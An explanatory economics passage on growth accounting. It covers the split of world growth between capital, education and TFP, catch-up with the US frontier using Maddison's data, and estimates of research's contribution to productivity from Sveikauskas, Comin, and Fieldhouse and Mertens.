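Putting this into the growth-accounting equation and collecting the terms in g(Y/L) gives:

```
(1 – α) × g(Y/L) = α × g(K/Y) + (1 – α) × g(H) + g(A)
```

Dividing through by 1 – α leaves growth in output per worker on its own:

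```
g(Y/L) = [α / (1 – α)] × g(K/Y) + g(H) + g(A) / (1 – α)
```

With a capital share of 0.35, the last term multiplies TFP growth by 1/0.65, or 1.54. A 1% rise in TFP first raises output by 1%. Capital then grows by 1% to match, which adds 0.35% to output. Capital grows by a further 0.35% to match that increase, which adds 0.12%, and so on, until the total reaches 1.54%.

In the world accounts for 1960–2000, capital per worker grew by 2.9% a year and output per worker by 2.3%, so the capital-output ratio rose by about 0.6% a year. The same data give two quite different splits of the growth in output per worker. Both columns add up to 2.2 rather than 2.3 because of rounding.

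| Part of growth in output per worker | Capital measured per worker | Capital measured against output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Education | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| TFP | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| TFP's share of the 2.3 points | 39% | 60% |

Education's contribution rises too, because more skilled workers also make investment more profitable.

Bosworth and Collins prefer capital per worker. They accept that some investment responds to productivity, but doubt that the response is always just large enough to keep the capital-output ratio constant. Taxes, access to finance and other conditions also affect how much firms invest. In their data, differences in TFP growth explain only 13% of the variation across countries in the growth of capital per worker. They also cite Charles Jones's objection that the alternative method partly assumes its result. In an economy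 that has settled into steady growth, the capital-output ratio is constant by definition, so the method attributes none of the growth to capital, however much the economy has accumulated.

They also take the negative correlation across countries between TFP growth and growth in the capital-output ratio as a sign that the alternative goes too far. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in measuring output growth would produce a negative correlation even if the method were sound. If a country overstates its output growth, its measured TFP growth will be too high and its measured capital-output ratio will rise too slowly.

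The better figure depends on the purpose. For estimating how much slower growth would eventually be without new ideas, 1.4 points is closer to the right answer because it includes the investment those ideas induce. Over a few years, 0.9 points is safer, since factories and power stations take time to build and investment may not have caught up. TFP supplied about 23% of total world growth in 1960–2000 on the narrow measure and about 35% on the broad one, where total growth includes growth in the number of workers.

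The choice makes little difference for the 2010s. Even if capital's weight were a half, which would double TFP's contribution, TFP would account for only 0.2 percentage points of the 3.3% annual growth in The Conference Board's figures for 2011–19.

### Is growth mostly accumulation?

If capital dominates the recent accounts, growth may come mainly from saving, investing and schooling. Economists argued about this most fiercely in the 1990s, over East Asia's growth.

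Paul Romer and Howard Pack held that East Asian countries had grown quickly by learning to use technology that richer countries already had. Romer called the difference in know-how an "idea gap." The opposing view rested on calculations by Alwyn Young, who found modest TFP growth in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau could not rule out that the same four economies had made no technical progress at all. Drawing on Young's work, Paul Krugman argued that growth based on more investment and schooling had to slow down. A country cannot keep raising its investment rate or the share of its children in school forever, and each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before.

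Collins and Bosworth tested the two views on a wider group of economies: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Output per worker in the group grew by 4.2% a year from 1960 to 1994. Growth in capital per worker contributed 2.5 percentage points of that, education 0.6 and TFP 1.1. TFP's share, about a quarter, was smaller than in the world as a whole.

They then varied the assumptions. With a capital share of 0.3 instead of 0.35, TFP growth rises to 1.4 points. With a capital share of 0.4 and a 12% return to each year of schooling, it falls to 0.4. TFP therefore accounts for about a tenth to a third of growth per worker. Accumulation contributes more than TFP across that whole range, but how much more is very uncertain.

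Crediting productivity with the investment it induces narrows the lead but doesn't reverse it. Multiplying productivity's 1.1 points by 1.54 gives 1.7, or 40% of growth per worker. Capital still contributes 1.6 points, because the region's capital stock grew by 9.9% a year and its output by only 6.8%. Investment was well above what capital needed to keep up with output, so it is hard to explain all of it as an automatic response to better technology.

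Part of the earlier disagreement arose because many studies mistakenly used investment as a share of GDP to measure growth of the capital stock. Taiwan invested 20.0% of its GDP, slightly less than the 20.8% average for industrial countries, but its capital stock grew by 12.2% a year, compared with 4.5% in those countries. Taiwan started with little capital, and its investment rose with its fast-growing GDP, so a similar share of GDP produced a much larger percentage increase in the stock. In Bosworth and Collins's later data, differences in investment rates explain only 8% of the variation in capital growth across countries.

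The accounts support Krugman's forecast for East Asia less well than his description of how the region had grown. Collins and Bosworth found that TFP growth there had risen to 1.6 points a year in 1984–94, and suggested that growth could continue as productivity took over from investment. In the later accounts, which use somewhat different data, TFP growth in the 1990s was only 0.5 points a year. But that figure isn't a reliable test of his forecast either, because the decade includes the Asian financial crisis, when output fell much faster than the capital stock could.

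Romer's side can also reasonably reply that a Korean firm that buys a modern Japanese machine is adding to its capital and adopting foreign technology at the same time, yet growth accounting attributes much of the gain to capital. Low measured TFP growth shows that East Asia's progress required a great deal of equipment and therefore saving. It does not show that the region learned little from abroad, or that the same investment would have paid off without the foreign methods.

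The strongest case for accumulation comes from a much longer record. In *Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Tamura, Dwyer and colleagues (2012) assembled data for 168 countries, with records for some going back to 1820 or earlier. They attribute about 80% of the growth in output per worker to physical capital and human capital, the productive skill of the workforce. This result depends heavily on how they measure human capital. In their preferred measure, each generation builds on the skills of the one before, so human capital can keep growing after years of schooling have leveled off.

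Tamura and colleagues find that inputs and TFP explain about equal parts of the differences in growth between countries when they use a more conventional measure based on schooling and work experience. With the new measure, inputs explain between 66% and 90%. But much of what one generation passes on to the next is knowledge that someone had to discover. Counting this knowledge as human capital attributes the contribution of those discoveries to inputs instead of TFP, without making them less important.

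Percentages like these describe differences between countries, but people often confuse them with TFP's share of growth itself. Bosworth and Collins find that TFP accounts for 54% of the differences in growth per worker, but 39% of average growth. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare attribute about 90% of the differences to TFP, but most of the average growth in output per person to inputs. If every country added capital at the same steady rate, capital could supply most of the world's growth without explaining any of the differences between countries.

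Accumulation clearly accounted for a large part of world growth, and a larger part of East Asia's. The claim that it accounted for nearly all growth depends on giving capital a high weight or defining human capital very broadly.

### Why the remainder is not technology

The remainder contains every error in measuring the inputs, along with anything else that affects output. For example, world TFP fell during the pandemic in 2020 and recovered in 2021, although people had not lost any technical knowledge. Governments closed businesses, which left offices, restaurants and aircraft idle. The accounts still included most of that capital as an input, so the loss of output appeared as a loss of productivity.

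Longer periods have the same problem. In Latin America, measured TFP fell by 2.3% a year throughout the 1980s, during a debt crisis. Bosworth and Collins list political turmoil, outside shocks, changes in policy and institutions, and measurement error among the things that can affect measured TFP. Any of these can raise or lower it for years without any new inventions.

Education's contribution is particularly uncertain. Bosworth and Collins compared two sources on years of schooling in 73 countries. The sources agreed closely on average levels, but much less on how far schooling had risen since 1960. Even with perfect data, the estimate would depend on the value assigned to a year of school. Wage studies may overstate that value if employers use diplomas mainly to identify people who were already able, and understate it if educated workers also help their colleagues or speed up the spread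 of new methods. Raising the assumed return from 7% to 12% would move about 0.2 percentage points of annual world growth from TFP to education.

Technology can also raise growth without appearing in the remainder. When a firm buys software or a faster machine, growth accounting treats the purchase as investment and credits capital with the normal return on it. Only a gain beyond that return appears as TFP. In the United States, TFP growth slowed from 1.5% to 0.8% in 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, while capital spending, including spending on AI, drove the growth in output per hour. The slowdown in TFP is therefore weak evidence that AI did nothing for the economy.

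The 0.9-point remainder is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what technology added to growth per worker between 1960 and 2000, because it includes gains that have nothing to do with technology and leaves out technology that firms bought as equipment.

### Why the accounts cannot show causes

Growth accounting divides past growth into parts, but it cannot show how a change in one part would have affected the others. Bosworth and Collins give the example of a country where capital per worker and TFP both rise quickly. The accounts are consistent with three explanations. Better technology may have made investment more attractive, new equipment may have made further innovations possible, or a third factor, such as a more reliable legal system, may have encouraged both.

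Losing one source of growth can therefore reduce total growth by more than that source's measured contribution. If TFP had not grown at all between 1960 and 2000, subtracting its 0.9 points from world growth of 4.0% would leave 3.1%, and a doubling time of 22 years instead of 17. If investment had also slowed enough to keep the capital-output ratio on its actual path, growth would have been 2.6% and the doubling time 27 years. Choosing between those answers requires evidence about how investors behave, which the accounts do not contain.

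Removing 1.7 points for the growing workforce likewise assumes that output per worker would have risen just as fast with fewer people. Some of the added workers became researchers, so a smaller population might have produced fewer new ideas. But each worker might have had more land and equipment.

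## Separating catch-up from growth at the frontier

Catch-up is the difference between actual world growth and the growth that would have occurred if output per person in every country had risen by the same percentage as in the United States, which represents the frontier. Each country's actual population is used in both cases.

Subtracting US growth in output per person from world growth understates catch-up, because population grew faster in poor countries, which pulled the world average down. According to Maddison's *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, world output per person grew by 2.12% a year from 1950 to 2003 and US output per person by 2.10%, so this method would show almost no catch-up. Yet over those years Japan rose from 20% of the US level to 73%, and China from 5% to 17%.

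### A two-country example

Suppose a rich country and a poor one each start with 100 people. Over 35 years, the rich country doubles its output per person and its population stays the same, while the poor country's population doubles. The table compares two cases for the poor country, one in which its output per person also doubles and one in which it triples.

| | Start | Poor country keeps pace | Poor country catches up |
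|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country: people × output each | 100 × 10 | 100 × 20 | 100 × 20 |
| Poor country: people × output each | 100 × 2 | 200 × 4 | 200 × 6 |
| World output | 1,200 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| World output per person | 6.00 | 9.33 | 10.67 |
| Growth of world output per person | | 1.26% a year | 1.64% a year |

The rich country grows by 1.98% a year. When the poor country grows at the same rate, the shortcut gives catch-up of –0.72 points, even though the poor country has not fallen behind. When the poor country rises from a fifth of the rich country's level to three-tenths, the shortcut still gives –0.34 points. The correct figure for catch-up in this second case is 0.38 points a year, the difference between the last two columns.

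The general rule has three terms:

```
World growth per person = frontier growth
                        + Σ wᵢ × (gᵢ – frontier growth)     [catch-up]
                        + Σ wᵢ × (nᵢ – n)                   [population shift]
```

Here w is a country's share of world output, g is the growth of its output per person, n with a subscript is its population growth, and n without a subscript is world population growth. The population shift is negative whenever population grows fastest in countries that produce less than the average per person.

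### Splitting world growth since 1950

Maddison divides the world into twelve countries and regions, which is enough for a good approximation. The poorer regions' share of world population rose from 78% in 1950 to 86% in 2003. If output per person had stayed at its 1950 level in every region, this change alone would have cut the world average from $2,113 to $1,723 (in 1990 dollars), or by 0.39% a year.

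US output per person roughly tripled, from $9,561 to $29,037. Multiplying $1,723 by the same factor gives $5,233, which would have been the world average in 2003 if every region had grown as fast as the US. The actual figure was $6,516, about 25% higher, so catch-up added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth. The same calculation for shorter periods shows that catch-up came in two bursts.

| Period | World growth per person | US growth per person | Population shift | Catch-up |
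|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 2.87% | 2.42% | –0.37 points | 0.82 points |
| 1973–90 | 1.37% | 1.94% | –0.57 points | 0.00 points |
| 1990–2003 | 1.79% | 1.73% | –0.41 points | 0.47 points |
| 1950–2003 | 2.12% | 2.10% | –0.39 points | 0.41 points |

The three shorter periods average 0.47 points instead of 0.41 because each starts from its own income levels. A fair summary is 0.4 to 0.5 points. The calculation leaves out population shifts within a region, such as faster population growth in Africa's poorer countries, so true catch-up may have been slightly larger.

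During the postwar boom, world product doubled every 14.5 years. Without catch-up, doubling would have taken 17.5 years, assuming the same population growth. Catch-up therefore explains much of the boom's speed, but frontier growth and population growth alone would still have produced an unusually short doubling time.

Measurement matters most for China. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) explains that the newest Maddison data use the economist Harry Wu's estimates, which generally show slower growth in China than the official rates and therefore higher output in the 1950s. If Maddison's older tables overstated Chinese growth by one percentage point throughout 1950–2003, correcting it would lower catch-up from 0.41 points to 0.35. Bolt's chapter for the OECD supports the older tables in another respect. It tested several ways of projecting output backward and found that Maddison's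 1990 price comparison gives the most plausible results.

### Who caught up, and when

The next table gives output per person as a percentage of the US level. The last column shows how much higher or lower world output was in 2003 than it would have been if each region's output per person had grown at the US rate since 1950.

| Region | 1950 | 1973 | 1990 | 2003 | Effect in 2003, $ trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
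| Western Europe | 48% | 68% | 69% | 69% | +2.4 |
| Japan | 20% | 69% | 81% | 73% | +2.0 |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 78% | 80% | 77% | 79% | 0.0 |
| China | 5% | 5% | 8% | 17% | +4.4 |
| India | 6% | 5% | 6% | 7% | +0.3 |
| Other Asia | 10% | 12% | 13% | 15% | +1.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 22% | 30% | 23% | 22% | 0.0 |
| Russia | 32% | 39% | 34% | 22% | –0.4 |
| Rest of the former Soviet Union | 26% | 33% | 26% | 15% | –0.5 |
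| Latin America | 26% | 27% | 22% | 20% | –1.0 |
| Africa | 9% | 8% | 6% | 5% | –1.0 |

Western Europe and Japan supplied about three-quarters of the net catch-up between 1950 and 1973. Output per person grew by about 4% a year in Western Europe and 8% in Japan. Maddison argues that prewar stagnation and wartime destruction gave Europe room to catch up, and that American aid, freer trade and governments' commitment to growth helped it do so.

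Western Europe's output per person then appears to stop catching up at just under 70% of the US level, partly because Europeans worked less. In Britain, hours worked per head of population fell from 750 a year in 1973 to 694 in 2003, while in the United States they rose from 704 to 746. British output per hour rose from 67% of the US level to 79% over the same period. Productivity therefore kept catching up for longer than output per person did.

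Elsewhere in East Asia, output per person grew by 4.8% a year in Singapore, 5.4% in Hong Kong, 6.3% in South Korea and 6.6% in Taiwan between 1952 and 1978. These economies were too small to raise the world average much. Between 1973 and 1990, net catch-up was close to zero because gains in Japan, China and other parts of Asia roughly offset losses in Latin America, Africa and the Soviet bloc.

Output per person in China grew 2.3% a year in 1952–78 and 6.6% a year in 1978–2003. Between 1990 and 2003, China's catch-up with the United States added about $3.2 trillion to world output, more than the $2.5 trillion of net catch-up for the whole world. The other countries behind the United States therefore lost ground as a group.

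India's growth picked up later. Its output per person grew by 1.7% a year in 1952–78, 2.6% in 1978–90, 3.9% in 1990–2003 and 6.5% in 2003–06. The first of those rates was below the US rate, so India fell behind the United States for decades and was only slightly closer to it in 2003 than in 1950.

More recently, growth at the frontier has slowed. In The Conference Board's data, output per hour in the United States grew by 2.2% a year in 2000–07 and only 0.8% in 2011–19. In China it grew by 9.5% and then 7.9%, so China kept catching up at almost the same speed. Poland (3.0%) and Romania (4.2%) also gained on the United States in 2011–19, while Brazil (0.4%), Mexico (–0.1%) and South Africa (–0.2%) fell further behind.

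World output per hour grew by 2.4% a year in 2011–19, 1.6 percentage points faster than in the United States. This gap suggests that countries behind the frontier contributed a larger share of world growth in the 2010s than in the second half of the twentieth century. It is only a partial estimate of catch-up, because it leaves out shifts in hours worked between countries.

### How much of the catch-up was productivity

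Subtracting the 0.4 points of catch-up in output per person from the world's TFP growth would not isolate growth in frontier technology, because part of that catch-up comes from follower countries adding machines and schooling.

| Growth per year | Output per person | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1952–78 | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| United States, 1952–78 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| China, 1978–2003 | 6.6% | 3.0% |
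| United States, 1978–2003 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

In Maddison's accounts, South Korea's output per person grew four percentage points a year faster than that of the United States, but its TFP grew only 0.2 points faster. Much of South Korea's growth came from capital per worker, which rose by 8.8% a year. China's lead in TFP growth was 2.3 points, about half its lead in output per person. Separating catch-up in TFP from growth at the frontier requires repeating the calculation with each country's TFP growth and suitable weights.

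Gallardo-Albarrán and Inklaar compared 33 countries and found that, over the past century, capital came to account for less of the difference in output per worker and productivity for more. In 1913, capital accounted for 29% of the difference and productivity for 47%. By 2011, capital's share had fallen to 10%, while productivity's had risen to more than two-thirds. They conclude that poorer countries have almost exhausted the potential to close the gap through investment alone. Investment will still matter, since rising productivity leads to more of it.

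### Lucas's model of late starters

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that catch-up should raise world growth for a time and then fade. In *The Industrial Revolution* (2004), he describes a world in which all countries were about equally poor until roughly 1800. A few then began sustained growth, and the others joined at different dates. Late starters grow faster than the leaders did because they can learn from richer economies, and they slow down as they approach the leaders' income.

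The essay gives this account in words. A simple equation with the same properties is:

```
Follower's growth = frontier growth + b × ln(frontier income / follower's income)
```

If the frontier grows by 2% a year and b is, for illustration, 2.5%, a country that starts at a fifteenth of the frontier's income grows by 8.8% a year at first. Its growth falls to 5.5% when it reaches a quarter of the frontier's income and 3.7% when it reaches half. A country that starts later faces a wider gap, so it grows faster once it begins.

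The contribution of catch-up to world growth depends as much on the followers' share of world output as on how fast they grow. If followers have a tenth of the frontier's income and produce 10% of world output, they add 0.6 points to world growth. When they have a quarter of the frontier's income and produce half of world output, they add 1.7 points. Once they reach 70% of the frontier's income and produce 60% of world output, they add only 0.5 points. World growth therefore rises and later falls, even though the frontier grows at a constant rate.

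Lucas used this reasoning to explain why world production grew by 4% a year from 1960 to 2000, up from 2.4% in the first sixty years of the century. He attributed the acceleration mainly to the spread of industrial growth beyond Europe. Maddison's figures fit this explanation for 1950–2003 as a whole, when non-European countries supplied about four-fifths of net catch-up. They fit it less well for the boom years before 1973, when Western Europe supplied about 45% and non-European countries about 40%.

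The model's weakness is that it does not explain when a country starts to catch up, or why Africa, at 9% of the US level in 1950, failed to begin a rapid catch-up. Lucas blames socialist planning, corruption and lawlessness for keeping countries from starting, and expects those countries to start eventually. But the model does not allow for countries that begin catching up and then fall back, as Latin America and the Soviet Union did after 1973.

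*Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution* (Lucas 2009) presents a later version of the theory, limited to economies open to trade. Its five-parameter model predicts that both income levels and growth rates will converge. The restriction makes the theory more plausible, but forecasting for the whole world then also requires forecasting which countries will be open.

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) are less optimistic than Lucas about late starters. In their model, a country can use modern research methods only if its entrepreneurs have a minimum level of skill, and that minimum depends on the technological frontier. A country that waits may therefore find it harder to join, whereas in Lucas's model waiting leads to faster growth later.

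Lucas predicted that as fewer countries were left to catch up, world population growth would drop below 1% a year and production growth would fall back toward 3%. Both have happened, but the match is less impressive than it looks, because catch-up in China and elsewhere still contributes a good deal to today's 3%, and growth at the frontier has been slower than in the postwar decades. When catch-up ends, world growth could fall well below 3%. If output per person grew at 1.7% a year in every country, the US average since 1820, and world population stopped growing, world product would take 41 years to double.

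### Has the gap between countries narrowed?

The income gap between rich and poor countries widened for most of the industrial age. Pritchett (1997) estimates in *Divergence, Big Time* that the ratio of income per person between the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold from 1870 to 1990. Bourguignon and Morrisson (2002) describe strong convergence after 1890 among European countries and their offshoots in America and the Pacific, while the gap between that group and everyone else grew.

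In Maddison's data, the gap in output per person between rich countries and the rest of the world stopped widening around 1990 and then narrowed. Output per person in Western Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, taken together, was 5.2 times that of the rest of the world in 1950, 6.9 times in 1990 and 6.1 times in 2003.

Other measures show convergence since 1950. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* reports that GDP per person at the 90th percentile of the world distribution was 72 times that at the 10th percentile in 1950 and 32 times in 2022. This ratio can fall even while the very poorest countries fall further behind, because they lie below the 10th percentile. For growth in world product, each country's share of world output matters more than either ratio. Catch-up in a country as large as China has a visible effect, but the same percentage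 gain in a small, poor country does not.

### Esfahani, Fernald and Hobijn on 1996–2014

In *World Productivity*, Fernald, Esfahani and Hobijn (2022) calculated world productivity growth by aggregating data from individual industries. They used two editions of the World Input-Output Database. The 2013 edition covers 35 industries in 40 countries, and the 2016 edition covers 56 industries in 43 countries. Each covers about 80% of world GDP in dollars.

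They treat each industry in each country, such as car manufacturing in Germany, as a separate producer. They apply growth accounting to each one, with purchased materials as an additional input and a correction for markups, the amounts by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. They then add up the industries' productivity growth, weighted by size, and compare the total with the productivity growth they get from world output, world hours and world capital. Much of the difference comes from changes in where people work:

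```
Labor reallocation = Σ (Wᵢ – W) × ΔLᵢ / world output
```

W with a subscript is an industry's hourly wage, W alone is the world average wage, and ΔL is the change in hours worked in that industry. An additional hour in a low-wage country counts as a full hour of world labor but adds less output than average. World productivity can therefore fall even if every industry becomes more productive. This can happen without migration if hours grow faster in low-wage countries, just as population growth in poor countries lowers world output per person.

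Workers moving between industries within the same country added less than 0.1 points a year. Shifts in hours between countries subtracted 0.4 points a year in the 2013 edition and 0.5 in the 2016 edition.

Some of this drag could reflect differences in skills or prices instead of productivity. When Fernald and colleagues divided workers into three skill groups, the drag increased. Even within each group, hours typically grew faster in low-wage countries. Esfahani, Fernald and Hobijn (2020) calculated in *World Productivity*, an earlier version of the study, that price differences between countries explain only about a third of the effect of labor shifts.

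The next table adds up the authors' country figures for industry productivity, in percentage points of world growth a year. The last column gives the effect of shifts in hours between countries. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| Period and edition | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Industry total | Shifts between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 (2013) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 1.13 | –0.08 |
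| 2001–04 (2013) | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.24 | –1.32 |
| 2005–07 (2013) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| 2001–04 (2016) | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.70 | –0.60 |
| 2005–07 (2016) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 2008–10 (2016) | –0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 | –0.44 |
| 2011–14 (2016) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.19 | –1.07 |

In the 2013 edition, the contribution of advanced economies to world industry productivity growth fell by 0.35 points between 2001–04 and 2005–07, while that of emerging economies rose by 0.29 points. World industry productivity therefore kept growing at about 1.2% a year. After 2007 emerging economies slowed too, and the world rate fell close to zero.

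The slowdown after 2007 is clear, but the exact offset before it is less certain. For 2001–04, the two editions give industry totals of 1.24 and 0.70 points, and they disagree even more about shifts between countries, largely because they construct the hours data for China and India differently. The emerging economies' contributions also don't measure catch-up directly. China's contribution can rise because its share of the world economy has grown, even if its productivity growth stays the same.

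### Choosing the frontier

Using the whole rich group as the frontier instead of the United States reverses the result for the postwar boom.

| Catch-up, in points a year | United States as frontier | Rich group as frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 0.82 | –0.41 |
| 1973–90 | 0.00 | –0.18 |
| 1990–2003 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1950–2003 | 0.41 | –0.17 |

Western Europe and Japan belong to the rich group, so their recovery counts as frontier growth in the last column, which makes the rest of the world appear to have fallen behind. After 1990 it makes little difference whether the frontier is the United States or the rich group, because the two grew at nearly the same rate.

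The United States is a better frontier than a group of countries for estimating how much growth required new ideas. Much of the growth in Western Europe and Japan before 1973 came from rebuilding and from adopting methods already in use in America. A group makes more sense for recent decades, when it also reduces the influence of events peculiar to one country.

An economist could instead define the frontier as the best firms in each industry, wherever they are. Some US growth would then count as catch-up, because ordinary American firms also copy better ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the best firms raise productivity by 1.5% a year, while the US average rises by 2% because other firms are closing the gap. Half a point of US growth is then catch-up. If the best firms improve by 3% a year, the average American firm is falling behind, and measuring catch-up against the US average overstates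 it by a full point. Measuring the actual rates requires data on individual firms, because national accounts and industry totals combine the best firms with the rest.

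## Estimating research's contribution from spending and returns

One way to estimate how much frontier growth comes from institutionalized research is to treat past research spending as a stock of capital. Economists calculate this stock in the same way as the stock of machinery, but here depreciation means that old results lose their value. The return is the additional yearly output that each dollar of the stock produces. Two formulas give research's contribution to growth:

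```
New stock    = old stock × (1 – depreciation rate) + research spending
Contribution = return × increase in stock / output
```

Suppose an economy has an output of 1,000 and a research stock of 100, and spends 15 on research this year. With 10% depreciation the stock loses 10, so it grows by 5. Without depreciation it grows by 15. The table gives research's contribution to growth at two rates of return.

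| | Private return of 20% | Social return of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% depreciation | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| No depreciation | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |

If TFP is growing by 1% a year, estimates of research's contribution range from a tenth of that growth to more than all of it. The private return is what the firm that paid for the research earns. The social return adds the gains to customers, imitators and later inventors, and subtracts rivals' losses. It is the right measure for explaining a country's growth, but it is much harder to estimate because the gains are spread across the economy and may take decades to appear.

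Depreciation also differs between a firm and a whole economy. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) give the example of a program that makes workers more productive until a better program replaces it. The first program's owner loses the income from it, but the economy keeps the original gain and adds a second one. Combining a social return with a depreciation rate based on firms' profits can therefore understate research's contribution.

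### The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate

In 1986 Leo Sveikauskas, in *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth*, applied the method to private US businesses outside farming. He was an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He counted only privately financed research and assumed that applied research took two years to affect production and basic research five. Applied research depreciated by 10% a year and basic research not at all. He took a return of 30% from earlier studies. For 1982, in 1972 dollars, the calculation is roughly this:

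```
Income from research:  0.30 × $127.7 billion = $38.3 billion
Share of output:       $38.3 billion / $1,083.4 billion = 3.5%
Contribution:          3.5% × 4.8% growth in the stock = 0.17 points
```

Sveikauskas's own method gives a slightly lower 0.16 points. His average for 1948–82 is 0.14 points a year, or 12% of the 1.2% annual TFP growth. The average rises to 0.33 points if applied research doesn't depreciate and falls to 0.09 if it depreciates by 20%. His other tests, which included different delays and a declining return, changed the 0.14 average by no more than 0.02 points.

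The estimate is low mainly because it counts only the direct benefits to industries that do research. If an aircraft manufacturer develops a better plane, the estimate excludes the airline's gain from flying it. Sveikauskas expected such indirect benefits to be larger than the direct ones. The contribution is proportional to the return, so a social return of 100% on the same stock would raise the contribution from 0.14 points to 0.47.

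### Comin's argument from free entry

Earlier studies that compared firms and industries often found social returns of 70% to 100%, enough for research to explain all of TFP growth. The economist Diego Comin thought these returns were too high. Well-managed firms may both do more research and become more productive for other reasons, so some of the measured return may come from good management. In *R&D*, Comin (2004) therefore estimated research's contribution by working backward from how little the United States spends on it.

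An earlier version, *R&D?* (Comin 2002), sets out the argument in detail. It starts from free entry, meaning that anyone who expects to profit from research can begin a project. People keep starting projects until the expected value of the resulting innovations is no higher than the cost of the research. The United States spent about 2% of GDP on nondefense research, so each year's innovations must have been worth about 2% of GDP to their owners.

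The next step is to work out how much new technology that sum represents. Comin assumes that innovations are built into capital goods, such as machines, which their owners sell at a markup over cost. Capital receives about a third of output. With prices 20% above cost, a sixth of that is profit for innovators, or 5.6% of output. If investors require a 7% return and output grows by 3.4% a year, technology grows at this rate:

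```
Technology growth = (required return – output growth)
                    / (profit share / research share – 1)
                  = (7% – 3.4%) / (5.6% / 2% – 1)
                  = 2.0% a year
```

In his model, each 1% of technology growth raises output per worker by about 0.1%, including the effect of the investment it induces. Research therefore contributes about 0.2 percentage points a year.

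Assuming that innovations are more useful does not change this result much. Buyers would pay more for better machines, so each innovation would be worth more to its owner, and research spending of 2% of GDP would imply fewer innovations. With prices 50% above cost instead of 20%, a given amount of new technology has two and a half times the effect on output, but technology grows only 0.8% a year, so research's contribution is still 0.2 percentage points.

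Comin also argues that researchers cannot be making one another's work much cheaper, because research would then become steadily more attractive and its share of GDP would rise, whereas his main calculation treats that share as constant. After allowing for delays and for new products that replace whole groups of old ones, he concludes that research contributed less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of the 2.2% annual growth in US productivity after the Second World War.

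Free entry describes firms reasonably well but governments poorly. The federal government funded an average of 35% of US nondefense research between 1953 and 1994, according to Comin's own figures. A health agency that pays for basic biology does not expect to recover the cost by selling the results, so its spending does not measure what they are worth.

Comin's method also makes the restrictive assumption that innovations come built into goods. This fits a patented machine, since anyone who wants the benefit has to buy one. But a rival can copy an unpatented design, and a better way of scheduling work may need no new equipment. Such ideas can raise output across the economy while earning their inventors almost nothing, and the method would miss most of that gain.

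Research has not stayed a constant share of the economy either. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) shows that the stock of business research capital, including software, rose from around 1% of GDP just after the Second World War to almost 15% in recent years. Comin says such an increase would happen if researchers made one another's work much cheaper, though it could have other causes.

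The numbers are also less robust than he suggests. He tries raising research spending to 3% of GDP and the required return to 10%, both higher than he thinks reasonable. His formula then gives a contribution of 0.6 to 0.8 points if new products make few old ones obsolete. His upper bound is best read as an estimate for research that firms do for profit and sell in the form of goods, not as a limit on the contribution of all research.

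### Evidence from government research budgets

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on government research from its later effects on productivity. This is difficult because governments may change research budgets for reasons that also affect productivity. For example, Congress may spend more during a recession or when a technology already looks promising.

To deal with this, they collected all the appropriations (legal authority to commit money) for research at five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They found 257 large changes and read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspaper articles to establish the motive for each. They set aside 46 that were made in response to short-run economic conditions, such as the increase for health research in the 2009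 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as putting a man on the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

They then estimated how business-sector TFP moved over the 15 years after each change in appropriations, controlling for earlier productivity, research capital, stock prices and other signs of future growth. They used appropriations instead of spending because agencies take years to spend the money, and businesses can anticipate the spending.

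An increase in nondefense appropriations large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1% had little effect on TFP for several years. After 15 years TFP was about 0.2% higher. The number of researchers and the value of new patents rose before TFP did, as one would expect if research caused the gain.

State and local governments also built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after these increases in government research funding, which accounts for some of the rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Excluding that part, a 1% increase in government research capital raises TFP by 0.11%. The capital is worth about 6% of GDP, so the yearly return is roughly 0.11 divided by 0.06, or 183%. Across the reliable estimates, the return ranges from 140% to 210% before subtracting depreciation of about 16%. For defense research, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect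 is positive or negative.

The contribution of nondefense research capital to TFP growth is the estimated effect multiplied by the growth of that capital. The last row is an average weighted by the length of each period.

| Period | TFP growth per year | Nondefense government research | Share of TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98% | 0.48 points | 24% |
| 1970–89 | 0.98% | 0.25 points | 26% |
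| 1990–2009 | 1.15% | 0.19 points | 17% |
| 2010–21 | 0.87% | 0.19 points | 22% |
| 1947–2021 | 1.31% | 0.29 points | 22% |

This is the source of Fieldhouse and Mertens's claim that government-funded research accounts for one fifth of business-sector TFP growth. An earlier draft said one quarter, but they were already using one fifth by November 2024. The change is smaller than it sounds, because their current estimates are 21% to 23%, depending on how much productivity growth they attribute to infrastructure. If a 1% increase in research capital raised TFP by just over 0.12% instead of 0.11%, the share would again be a quarter. Modest changes in method can change the estimated increase in TFP by that much. Without any correction for infrastructure, it is 0.15%.

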